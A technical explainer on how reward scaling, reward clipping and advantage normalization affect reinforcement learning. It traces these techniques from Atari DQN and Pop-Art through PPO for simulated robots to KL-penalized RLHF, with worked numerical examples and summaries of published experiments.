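# Reward scaling, reward clipping and advantage normalization, from game and robot control to RLHF

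## What is being rescaled, and what each change does to the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward can be points in a video game or distance walked in a robot simulator. In language model training, it can be a second network's score for each finished answer. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and training adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

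The size of rewards often depends on arbitrary choices made by whoever wrote the game or simulator, so programmers rarely pass rewards to the learner unchanged. They clip large rewards, divide rewards by an estimate of their spread, or standardize quantities later computed from them. Some of these changes affect only how fast and how steadily the agent learns, but others change which behavior counts as best, so the agent gets better at a task nobody meant to set. Following one reward through a typical update helps distinguish the two kinds.

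### One reward through a PPO update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the method involved in most of this history. PPO was first used on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

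The return at a step is the sum of rewards from that step onward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by gamma to the power k. Suppose an agent finishes an episode in two steps, with reward 0 for the first and 8 for the second. If gamma is 1, which is the usual choice in RLHF according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the return is 8 at both steps.

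Whether a return of 8 is good depends on what return was expected. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns. The advantage is the actual return minus this prediction, which is called the baseline. If the return is 8 at both the first and second steps, and the critic predicts 5 and then 6, the advantages are 3 and 2.

In practice PPO uses a less noisy calculation. A whole return is noisy because it mixes everything that happens later in the episode into the credit for one action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proposed working from one-step surprises instead. Each surprise is the reward plus the critic's (discounted) prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the current one. Here the surprises are 0 + 6 − 5 = 1 and 8 + 0 − 6 = 2. The estimator adds up the surprises from a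 step onward, shrinking each later one by a further factor of gamma times a second parameter, lambda. With lambda at 0.95, the first action's advantage is 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9. Setting lambda to 1 gives the full 3, which is unbiased however bad the critic is but keeps all the noise. Setting it to 0 gives 1, which is much less noisy but wrong whenever the critic is wrong.

The policy gradient uses the 2.9 as a weight. It multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by that action's advantage, so a positive advantage pushes the action's probability up, and a larger one pushes it harder.

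PPO makes several passes over each batch of data, and during those passes the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. To limit the damage, the method tracks the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and maximizes

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

with ε at, say, 0.2. For an advantage of 2.9 the objective stops rising once the ratio reaches 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this ratio clipping and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. Ratio clipping has nothing to do with reward clipping, which cuts the reward itself to a fixed interval. The two share a word and often a codebase.

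Ratio clipping also gives less protection against badly scaled rewards than one might hope. The ratio starts at exactly 1, so the clip is inactive on the first gradient step, and an advantage of 29 has its full effect on the gradient, just as one of 2.9 would. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) makes the general point that the clip removes the incentive to move further once the ratio has left the interval, but does not bound the step that takes it out. In the paper's toy problem, with one narrow peak of reward and noise everywhere else, the policy found the peak but drifted off it around the tenth iteration and did not return.

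Several copies of the environment run for a fixed number of steps. The program shuffles the resulting data, splits it into minibatches, computes a gradient on each, and passes each gradient to Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each parameter's step from running averages of past gradients.

Reward clipping and reward scaling act at the start of this path, before the rewards reach the critic. Advantage normalization acts near the end, subtracting the mean of a set of advantages and dividing by their standard deviation. The widely copied OpenAI code does this separately within each minibatch. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track) lists this among thirteen core details.

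Where the change is made matters because changing the rewards also changes what the critic must predict, while changing the advantages does not. When the policy and critic share a network, PPO maximizes the clipped policy term, minus a multiple of the critic's squared error, plus a multiple of the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. Even multiplying all rewards by a constant changes the balance between these terms. If the constant is ten, the policy term grows tenfold, the critic's term grows a hundredfold once its errors have grown in proportion, and the entropy term does not grow.

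### What leaves the best policy alone

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies two ways to change the rewards without changing which policy earns the highest expected return. The first is to multiply every reward by the same positive constant. The second is to choose a function of the states, called a potential, and add the change in its value to the reward for each move between states. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change may give a worse policy the highest expected return.

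In an example with no discounting, plan A lasts two steps and gives a reward of 0, then 8. Plan B lasts ten steps and gives a reward of 1 on five of them.

| Change to every reward | Plan A total | Plan B total | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | A |
| Multiply by 10 | 80 | 50 | A |
| Add 0.5 per step | 9 | 10 | B |
| Clip to [−1, 1] | 1 | 5 | B |

The constant factor stretches both totals alike, but the added half point favors Plan B, which collects it ten times while Plan A collects it only twice. Any bonus above 0.375 per step is enough to reverse the order here. Subtracting a constant favors the shorter plan instead. The mean reward over the twelve steps of the two plans is about 1.08, and centering the rewards by subtracting it leaves Plan A with 5.8 and Plan B with −5.8. Plan A was already better, but its lead grows from 3 points to almost 12 because it is shorter. In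 a task where the long plan was the right one, the same subtraction could make quitting early look best. Careful implementations of reward scaling therefore divide the rewards without subtracting a constant.

When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every total by the same amount and leaves the goal unchanged. When lengths vary, the potential rule shows that a designer can still safely add a constant once per episode, though not at every step. If the potential is −k in every ordinary state and 0 at the end of the episode, and gamma is 1, the added reward is zero on every move except the last, which gains k. In language model training, the reward model gives one score to a whole response, so shifting that score by a constant is harmless. Shifting the reward of every token (the word or piece of a word that the language model emits at each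 step) favors longer or shorter responses, depending on the sign.

Clipping fails for a different reason. It maps 8 and 1 to the same number, so a learner that sees only clipped rewards cannot tell that Plan A's single reward was larger than all of Plan B's combined. A gentler squashing function that keeps large rewards larger than small ones can also misrank the plans, because preserving the order of individual rewards does not necessarily preserve the order of their sums. If we take the square root of every reward, for example, Plan A scores 2.8 and Plan B scores 5. The Atari systems of the 2010s clipped rewards anyway, to keep training stable.

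Clipping or a per-step bonus does not always change the best policy. If Plan B gave no reward on any step, Plan A would be better under every row of the table. The 1999 result concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of which changes preserve the optimal policies of one given environment. This set is larger, because it includes any new rewards that leave the same actions best in every state. Checking that condition requires already knowing the best actions, so it is little help in choosing a preprocessing step. They also studied which changes preserve preferences between gambles over whole trajectories, where the learner must rank mixtures of outcomes as well as identify the best one. The only changes allowed then are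 positive scaling, shaping with a potential that takes the same value in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to rewards the agent can never reach.

Subtracting a baseline b from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided b can depend on the state but not on the action taken. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is b times the sum, over actions, of each action's probability times the gradient of its log-probability. Each term in that sum equals the gradient of the action's probability. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to 0, and b drops out. The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a return of 8 is a poor result in some state. Without a baseline, that return still pushes up the probability of whatever the agent did, and only many samples correct the error. With a baseline of 9, it pushes the probability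 down immediately.

Some methods slightly break the condition that b must not depend on the action. They sample several responses to one prompt and use the mean reward as the baseline, but that mean includes the response being judged. Lambert shows that averaging only the other responses keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, and that the two versions differ by a fixed factor. With four responses, the ordinary mean gives three quarters of the unbiased advantage, so the gradient estimate is smaller but points in the same direction.

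Advantage normalization also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, a step the baseline argument does not cover. Within one set, all advantages are divided by the same positive number, so the division cannot change which actions gain probability relative to others. But the standard deviation differs between sets, so the division magnifies the advantages in a minibatch where all were tiny and shrinks them in one with a few huge values. As a result, the average over many minibatches no longer weights experience as the original rewards did.

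### A KL penalty gives the score a scale

In the cases so far, multiplying the rewards by a constant has not changed the best policy, but it can do so when the objective also contains a term that does not scale with the rewards.

RLHF normally penalizes the model for moving away from a reference, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Without this penalty, a model trained to maximize a reward model's score starts producing strange text. The penalty is beta times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, take the log of the ratio of the model's probability for an output to the reference's probability for it, and average this over the model's own outputs.

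One can solve for the policy that this objective favors. Write p(y) for the trained model's probability of response y, q(y) for the reference's, and r(y) for the score. The task is to maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − beta × Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026) adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

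r(y) − beta × ( log p(y) − log q(y) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Apart from r(y) and the two probabilities, everything in this line is the same for every response. Solving for p(y) therefore gives

p(y) proportional to q(y) × exp( r(y) / beta ).

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory. It says the language model literature largely rediscovered the result.

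Score and beta appear only as a quotient, so halving all the scores has exactly the same effect as doubling beta. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the reward model scores them one point apart, and beta, the KL coefficient, is 0.5. The best policy then favors the higher-scoring response by odds of exp(1/0.5), about 7.4 to 1. If the scores are halved and beta stays the same, the odds fall to exp(0.5/0.5), about 2.7 to 1, and the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response over the other falls from 88% to 73%.

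Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the odds. So when scores are normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, subtracting a fixed mean leaves the optimum unchanged, and dividing by a fixed standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying beta by s. GRPO later divided by a standard deviation computed separately for each prompt, which gives each prompt its own effective beta.

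The effect of rescaling also depends on where the KL penalty enters the computation. Lambert describes two arrangements. PPO for language models usually subtracts a per-token KL penalty from the per-token reward and computes advantages from the result, while GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. In the first arrangement, rescaling the combined rewards or the advantages scales the score and the penalty together, so their balance stays the same. In the second, normalizing the advantages rescales only the score, which can change the effective beta.

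An entropy bonus behaves the same way. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's outputs. If the reference is uniform, the second term is constant, so only the entropy matters. In the two-plan example, an agent choosing between the plans with an entropy bonus of weight 2 prefers Plan A at odds of exp(3/2), or about 4.5 to 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the odds to exp(30/2), or over three million to 1. Plan A is the better plan at both scales, but the agent used to try Plan B now and then, and after the rescaling it has in effect stopped exploring. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues lists the reward changes that preserve the policy when it maximizes return plus entropy at a fixed weight. The list includes potential-based changes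 but not positive scaling.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising beta to 0.04 in GRPO runs on mathematical reasoning delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. This result comes from one training recipe, but shrinking the scores without lowering beta to match would push in the same direction. The exponential formula also has limits as a guide to real training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, in which the current model periodically replaces the frozen reference. By the formula, the model after k such rounds should match one trained with beta divided by k. The reward model's scores did match, but the true reward, which the reward model only approximates, was significantly higher with resets. The two procedures have the same theoretical end point, but they approach it differently,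 and training stopped before reaching it.

Rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing beta throughout training, not just at the optimum. Halving the scores and keeping beta fixed gives exactly half the objective with the original scores and twice the beta. Only the overall size of the gradient differs, and the optimizer mostly compensates for that. Lambert notes that many recent programs for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. If they also have no entropy bonus, a constant factor can matter only through the size of the gradient.

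### What Adam cancels and what it does not

With plain gradient descent, multiplying the gradient by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Adam is supposed to remove this dependence. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. The step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the sum of the second average's square root and a tiny constant, epsilon. Multiplying every gradient by c multiplies the first average by c and the second by c squared, so the ratio of the first to the square root of the second stays the same.

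According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the factor cancels only if epsilon is zero and it stays the same at every time step. The factor must also multiply the whole gradient, which it doesn't do when a KL term, an entropy bonus or a critic's loss shares the parameters and scales differently.

Adam's epsilon is the smallest of these problems, though not always negligible. An ICLR Blog Track post found that OpenAI's PPO code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the PyTorch default. With this setting, a parameter whose gradients have a steady size of 0.0001 takes steps at 91% of their nominal size. Dividing the rewards by 100 reduces that to 9%. With the PyTorch default, it would still be 99% after that division.

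Drift is more serious, and reinforcement learning produces it all the time. An agent that improves collects larger returns, and its advantages may grow with them. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens to a parameter whose gradient has been constant for a long time and then jumps by a factor k. After n updates at the new size, Adam's step, relative to its normal size of 1, is

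( b1^n + k (1 − b1^n) ) / √( b2^n + k² (1 − b2^n) ),

where b1 and b2 are the decay rates of the two averages, commonly 0.9 and 0.999. The first average forgets the old gradients within a few dozen updates and the second takes thousands, so for a while the numerator reflects the new scale and the denominator the old one. For a tenfold jump, the formula gives a first step of 1.8 and a peak of about 5.2 some seventeen updates later. An agent that has just discovered a large reward thus takes its largest steps exactly when its data about that reward are thinnest.

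A fall in scale has the opposite effect and lasts longer. When k is one tenth, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size within fifty updates. After a thousand updates, they have recovered to only 16% of normal.

Ellis and colleagues also measured gradients in real training runs and found that they grew significantly after the objective changed, as it does in PPO with each new batch of data. Their remedy restarts Adam's internal step counter at each change and leaves the rewards as they are. With DQN, which learns the values of actions instead of a policy, this raised the human-normalized score on ten Atari games from 28.8% to 65.7%. Some of that gain may not come from controlling jumps in gradient size, because when the gradient does not jump, restarting the counter works like a learning-rate schedule, which often helps by itself.

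## Reward clipping in Atari and the attempts to replace it, 2013 to 2023

In 2013 a team at the AI company DeepMind set out to build one program that could learn to play many Atari 2600 games from the screen image, with the same network and settings for each. The program's reward was the change in the game's score, and Atari games keep score on very different scales. Winning a rally in Pong adds 1 point, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600.

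The program, DQN (deep Q-network), learns action values, which are the discounted returns to expect from taking a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. For each stored step, DQN computes a target equal to the reward plus gamma times the highest action value the network predicts for the next screen. It then moves its prediction for the action taken toward that target, with a gradient proportional to the gap. If the rewards in one game are a thousand times larger than in another, the gaps and gradients tend to be larger too, and a learning rate that suits one game can fail on the other.

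In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They evaluated the agent on the real game score. Clipping made it easier to use one learning rate on all seven games they tried, but they noted that the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". Their agent, DQN, beat all earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

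The 2015 version of DQN cut rewards to the interval from −1 to 1, which comes to the same thing because Atari scores are whole numbers. Later DQN variants kept the habit. (PPO code for simulated robots clips rewards too, but only at 5 or 10 and after scaling them.)

### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

Most nonzero Atari rewards are at least 1 in size, so clipping makes nearly all of them equal in size. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the agent then maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points, and a pellet is worth 25 by their figures. With clipping, the agent earns 1 for either, so it has no reason to go out of its way for a ghost.

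They wanted to drop clipping without losing stability. Scale matters a great deal in a deep network, because the gradient that reaches the lower layers is the prediction error times the last layer's weights. Both grow with the targets, so under plain gradient descent each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the targets. It keeps running averages of the targets Y and of their squares:

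μ ← (1 − β) μ + β Y

ν ← (1 − β) ν + β Y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here β is a small step size. The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of Y. To recover an action value, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

This creates a new problem. Whenever μ and σ change, the recovered values for every screen change with them, including values that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by editing the last layer at the same moment. Suppose that layer computes w·h + b from the features h below it. When the statistics move from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the program replaces

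w with (σ/σ′) w, and b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

For example, if μ is 10 and σ is 5, an output of 0.4 for some screen means a value of 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12. If a run of large targets then moves μ to 20 and σ to 10, the correction halves w and changes b to b/2 − 1, so the output for that screen becomes −0.8. The value is still 10 × (−0.8) + 20 = 12.

The program updates the statistics, then the last layer, and then takes a gradient step. A very large target therefore increases σ before the gradient step uses it, which limits its effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value, whatever the rewards are. With β at 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

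Pop-Art subtracts μ but adds it back before using a value to build the next target, so the subtraction does not change which policy is best. Subtracting a mean from every reward can change which policy is best.

A toy problem showed why the last-layer correction is necessary. A small network learned to output the value of binary numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed such a low learning rate to stay stable through these spikes that it barely improved between them. Rescaling without the correction allowed a higher learning rate, but each spike ruined the predictions for small numbers. Pop-Art used the same higher rate, adapted its statistics much faster, and had much lower error.

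Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They measured the median gradient size in each game and found the range that covered 95% of the games. With raw rewards and no normalization, that range spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could work. Clipping narrowed it to almost four orders, and Pop-Art to less than two, roughly from 1 to 20. The range stayed wide with clipping because clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards come, and a return is a sum of rewards.

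Pop-Art and clipping differed much less in their scores than in their gradients. The usual measure is the human-normalized score, which puts random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%, so the two methods roughly tied on the typical game, while very large gains on some games raised the mean. Scores improved dramatically on Centipede and Gopher but fell substantially on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more than the clipped agent.

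In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher than the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to planning a dozen or so seconds ahead. With so short a horizon, an agent trained on the true rewards may earn less over a whole game than one that tries to score often.

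### One network for 57 games

Scale matters more when a single network learns all the games at once, because games with large or frequent rewards produce the largest gradients and dominate the updates to the shared weights. Clipping only partly fixes this, because it limits the size of rewards but not their frequency, and returns also grow as the agent gets better at a game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, therefore gave each game its own μ and σ. They used IMPALA, a distributed method that trains a policy and a critic, with one critic output per game.

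If G is the return and n(s) is the critic's normalized prediction for game i, the weight on an action's log-probability gradient becomes

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − n(s).

The critic's unnormalized prediction is σᵢn(s) + μᵢ, so this weight is the ordinary advantage divided by σᵢ. Dividing by a fixed σᵢ does not change which policy is best within one game, but it determines how much each game influences the shared network. The policy's input does not include the game's name, so the game has to be identified from the screen.

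The table gives median human-normalized scores over the 57 games. Random and human starts are two ways of choosing where the test episodes begin.

| Agent | Clipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Unclipped, random starts | Unclipped, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| PopArt-IMPALA | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

The paper's text gives 110% with clipping and 101% without, but the second figure matches neither unclipped entry in its table. Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. Pop-Art almost closed the score gap between clipped and unclipped rewards, and it nearly doubled the score even with clipping. Hessel and colleagues also trained a version with a separate critic output for each game but no normalization. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra outputs do not explain the gain.

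The recorded statistics differed widely between games. During training, μ rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

### Squashing the return instead of the reward

Bowling shows the harm in clipping very simply. If an episode is a single throw and the reward is the number of pins that fall, a clipped agent gains nothing by knocking down ten pins instead of one. This is the example that Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used to motivate another replacement. They compressed the action values with the function

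h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z,

which grows roughly like a square root until the small linear term takes over. To build a target, the program undoes the compression on the network's next prediction, adds the reward, and compresses the sum:

target = h( r + gamma × h⁻¹(next prediction) ).

Compressing the whole return avoids the misranking that squashing each reward separately caused in the two-plan example. Plan A gets h(8), about 2.08, and Plan B gets h(5), about 1.50, so Plan A still ranks higher.

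Pohlen and colleagues proved that compressing returns leaves the best policy unchanged in any deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed returns, which differs from the compressed average. For example, an even chance of 0 or 80 points is worth 40 on average, but its average compressed value is 4.40. A certain 30 points has a compressed value of 4.87, so the agent takes the 30. The paper's proof that learning converges in random environments requires a discount factor below about 0.02 for this h, but Pohlen and colleagues trained with 0.999. They acknowledged that gap and left it to future work.

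Their full agent, which combined the compression with human demonstrations and an extra loss term for stability, beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. When they removed the compression on six games, scores fell significantly. Replacing it with Pop-Art also gave significantly worse results. They suspected that the demonstrations were the cause, because these put large rewards into the training data from the first update, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adjusted. The Pop-Art result may therefore reflect that setup more than a general difference between the two methods.

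By 2021, compressed targets had become the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021). Agent57, then the strongest Atari agent, used them. Pop-Art and compression were designed to handle differences in reward scale between games, and Dann and Thangarajah showed that both can fail when rewards grow within one game. They built a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and, once the player has scored 10 points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about a thousand times larger. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress past the Pong phase. The first Atlantis rewards probably inflate σ, which shrinks the learning signal from Pong to almost nothing, so the agent loses the skill it needs to reach Atlantis again.

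Compressed targets did somewhat better. They worked much better with the Atlantis rewards divided by 10, whereas Pop-Art learned reliably only after a division by 100. Both methods essentially failed in a version of Pong where each point a player scores is worth twice as much as that player's previous one.

Dann and Thangarajah's own method splits each reward into components no larger than 1 in size and learns a separate value for each. Some components are used only for larger rewards. The method did far better on both artificial games. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both competing methods in three and did worse than compressed targets in one. They noted that clipping is less prone to this failure because it hides the jump in rewards from the agent.

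### Clipping as a hint about how to play

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Pop-Art, a better way of fixing the scale of the rewards, could beat clipping. It used A2C, a method that trains a policy and a critic on several copies of a game in parallel, and compared clipping, Pop-Art and raw rewards on 57 games, with eight runs per game. Raw rewards did very badly, even though the optimizer, RMSProp, divides gradients by their recent size much as Adam does, and the program also capped the gradient's norm. Pop-Art did far better than raw rewards, but clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art, which suggests that clipping does more than fix the scale.

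The Pop-Art paper concluded that clipping also works as an inductive bias, a built-in assumption about what a good solution looks like. The assumption is that scoring often is a good way to play, which is true in many Atari games but not all. In Centipede and several other games, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor policy and Pop-Art scored much higher.

Hessel and colleagues tested whether such assumptions hold elsewhere by moving two complete agents to 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. One used the usual Atari heuristics, and the other replaced them with adaptive components, including Pop-Art and a learned discount factor. The adaptive agent did much better on average. This is weak evidence against clipping itself, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, and clipping can change them only if the program first sums them over repeated actions.

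Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, reached a similar verdict by another route. They left both rewards and targets alone and divided the error, the gap between target and prediction, by a number σ given by

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²),

where R is the reward at one step and G is the return. The variance of the discount factor γ looks odd, since γ is normally a constant. But it drops to zero on the last step of an episode, when there is no future left to count. If episodes last T steps and γ is otherwise close to 1, its variance is about 1/T. The second term thus accounts for the large errors at the ends of episodes, where the prediction has to fall to zero. With 100-step episodes, a reward variance of 1 and a mean squared return of 2,500, σ² is about 26 and the program divides errors by about 5. It computes these statistics from all the data the agent has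 ever seen, so there is no step size to tune.

The method brought the losses of 57 games into a narrow band, but it barely changed the scores of an agent that learned a single set of action values. This was probably mainly because the agent used Adam, which already rescales the updates. When plain gradient descent replaced Adam, the agent played about as well as random moves at every learning rate tested. Clipping had the best overall results of the scaling methods compared for this agent, with a significantly higher mean score.

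Return-based scaling helped greatly when one network learned ten sets of action values, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or raw rewards. Without it, the sets with large errors dominated training. For each episode, the agent chose which set to follow based on the real scores each had earned. It could therefore use the values learned from clipped rewards whenever they led to higher scores, and Schaul and colleagues thought this explained a good part of its advantage. Each method had only one run per game, so results for individual games are uncertain.

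Schaul and colleagues' data also showed that a policy pursuing clipped rewards could end up with the higher total score in Ms. Pac-Man. This complicates the standard example, because van Hasselt and colleagues had found that learning from true rewards helped in that game. According to Schaul and colleagues, clipping makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. In Asterix, however, the six-digit score counter resets when it reaches a million, which gives an unclipped agent a reward of −1,000,000 and would give a clipped agent −1. Pop-Art's statistics jumped after each reset and its play repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling stayed stable.

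### DreamerV3's tricks in PPO

Most of these experiments used methods that learn action values. In 2023 a fresh set of candidates for PPO came from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practices inside it. It had performed well on very different tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, and many researchers wondered whether its devices for handling scale would work elsewhere. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, put them into PPO. Three of them deal directly with the size of returns:

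- **Symlog predictions.** The critic predicts sign(x) ln(|x| + 1) instead of the return x, and the program inverts the function to read the prediction. A return of 1 becomes 0.69, a return of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a return of a million becomes 13.8.
- **Twohot encoding.** The critic spreads probability over 255 fixed values and predicts their average. In training, a return that falls between two neighboring values becomes a pair of weights on them. With neighbors at 3 and 4, a return of 3.25 puts 0.75 on the 3 and 0.25 on the 4.
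- **Percentile scaling.** The program tracks the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides the advantages by it, but only when that distance is greater than 1. Dividing by a standard deviation can magnify noise when rewards are rare and the deviation is tiny, and this threshold avoids that.

They also pulled the critic toward a slow-moving average of its own past outputs, and mixed 1% of uniformly random choice into the policy.

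Like Pohlen and colleagues' compression, symlog can make a critic misestimate the mean return when returns vary. If returns are 0 or 80 with equal chance, a critic that averages their symlog values predicts 8 instead of the true mean, 40. This does less harm in PPO, because the critic only helps estimate advantages. A bad critic can bias those estimates, but they still include the untransformed rewards.

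The tests covered all 57 Atari games, with and without clipping and with three runs per setting, and 35 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to control, with five runs. Unclipped Atari was the hard case because the highest possible score is 10 in Surround but 89 million in Video Pinball. In the Control Suite, every return already lies between 0 and 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues tested all the tricks together, each one alone, and all but one. The study took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

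With reward clipping, adding all the tricks left PPO's scores about the same. Without clipping, the tricks raised its scores to slightly below those of ordinary PPO with clipping. Symlog accounted for nearly all of this gain. Adding it alone to unclipped PPO improved scores dramatically, and it was the only trick whose removal hurt scores on Atari. Percentile scaling helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it.

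Twohot encoding seemed to hurt performance almost everywhere. Without symlog, its 255 values had to cover the range from −15,000 to 15,000 on unclipped games, so neighboring values were about 118 points apart. On the Control Suite, no single trick improved on plain PPO.

Symlog's large effect makes sense because PPO's advantage normalization keeps only the policy's part of the gradient at a steady size. The critic's part still grows with the square of the rewards. Sullivan and colleagues' PPO also shrank any gradient whose total norm exceeded 0.5, so if the policy and critic share a network, a huge critic error triggers that limit and shrinks the policy's part too. Percentile scaling was less needed because it acts on the advantages, which PPO already normalizes. If that normalization comes after percentile scaling, it largely cancels the scaling's effect.

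Clipping has another benefit that none of this gives PPO. As Sullivan and colleagues noted, it makes rewards effectively denser by giving all nonzero rewards equal weight. Symlog changes only what the critic predicts, so a rare, very large reward can still dominate the policy update. If one step in a minibatch of 4,096, the size they used, has an advantage of 1,000 and all the others are 1 or −1, the standard deviation is about 16, and normalization shrinks the ordinary advantages to about 0.06. Clipping the large reward to 1 before computing advantages would leave the ordinary ones near full size, which is useful because small, frequent rewards are a good guide to playing well in most Atari games.

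Hyperparameters inherited from years of Atari experiments with clipped rewards may also have favored clipping. Sullivan and colleagues automatically tuned the learning rate and the weights of the entropy and critic terms for the version with all the tricks, but found no improvement over the defaults.

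## Running reward scaling in PPO for simulated robots, 2017 to 2022

PPO's first test tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In most of them, a program controls the joints of a simple body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, and earns reward for moving forward without falling. Replacing each reward with −1, 0 or 1, as the Atari programs did, would hide the difference between a fast walk and a slow one. Dividing rewards by a constant keeps that difference and leaves the best policy unchanged, but someone has to choose the constant.

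At first researchers chose the reward scale by hand. Several papers multiplied all rewards by a constant, often 0.1, to get better results from DDPG, a method that learns action values for continuous controls such as joint torques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that the multiplier could have a large but inconsistent effect, and called for algorithms that do not depend on such settings. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) also listed DDPG's reward scale among the factors that made published results hard to reproduce.

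OpenAI Baselines, the repository where OpenAI published its PPO code in July 2017, came to include VecNormalize, a routine that automatically chooses the number to divide rewards by.

### The procedure

For each new reward r, the routine does four things:

1. R ← gamma × R + r
2. Add the new R to a running estimate of the variance of R.
3. r ← r / √(variance + epsilon), where epsilon is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
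4. Cut r to the interval from −c to c, where c is usually 5 or 10.

The variance covers every step since training began, and all steps count equally. If several copies of the environment run in parallel, each has its own R, but they share one variance.

A user asked on GitHub in 2018 why the code tracks R instead of the rewards. The reply, reproduced in Lightrun's *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates*, was that returns drive both the critic and the policy, so returns, rather than rewards, need to be a sensible size. Rewards of 100, −101, 102 and −99 largely cancel, so the returns stay fairly small. A steady reward of 10 is much smaller, but with gamma at 0.99 it produces returns of around 1,000.

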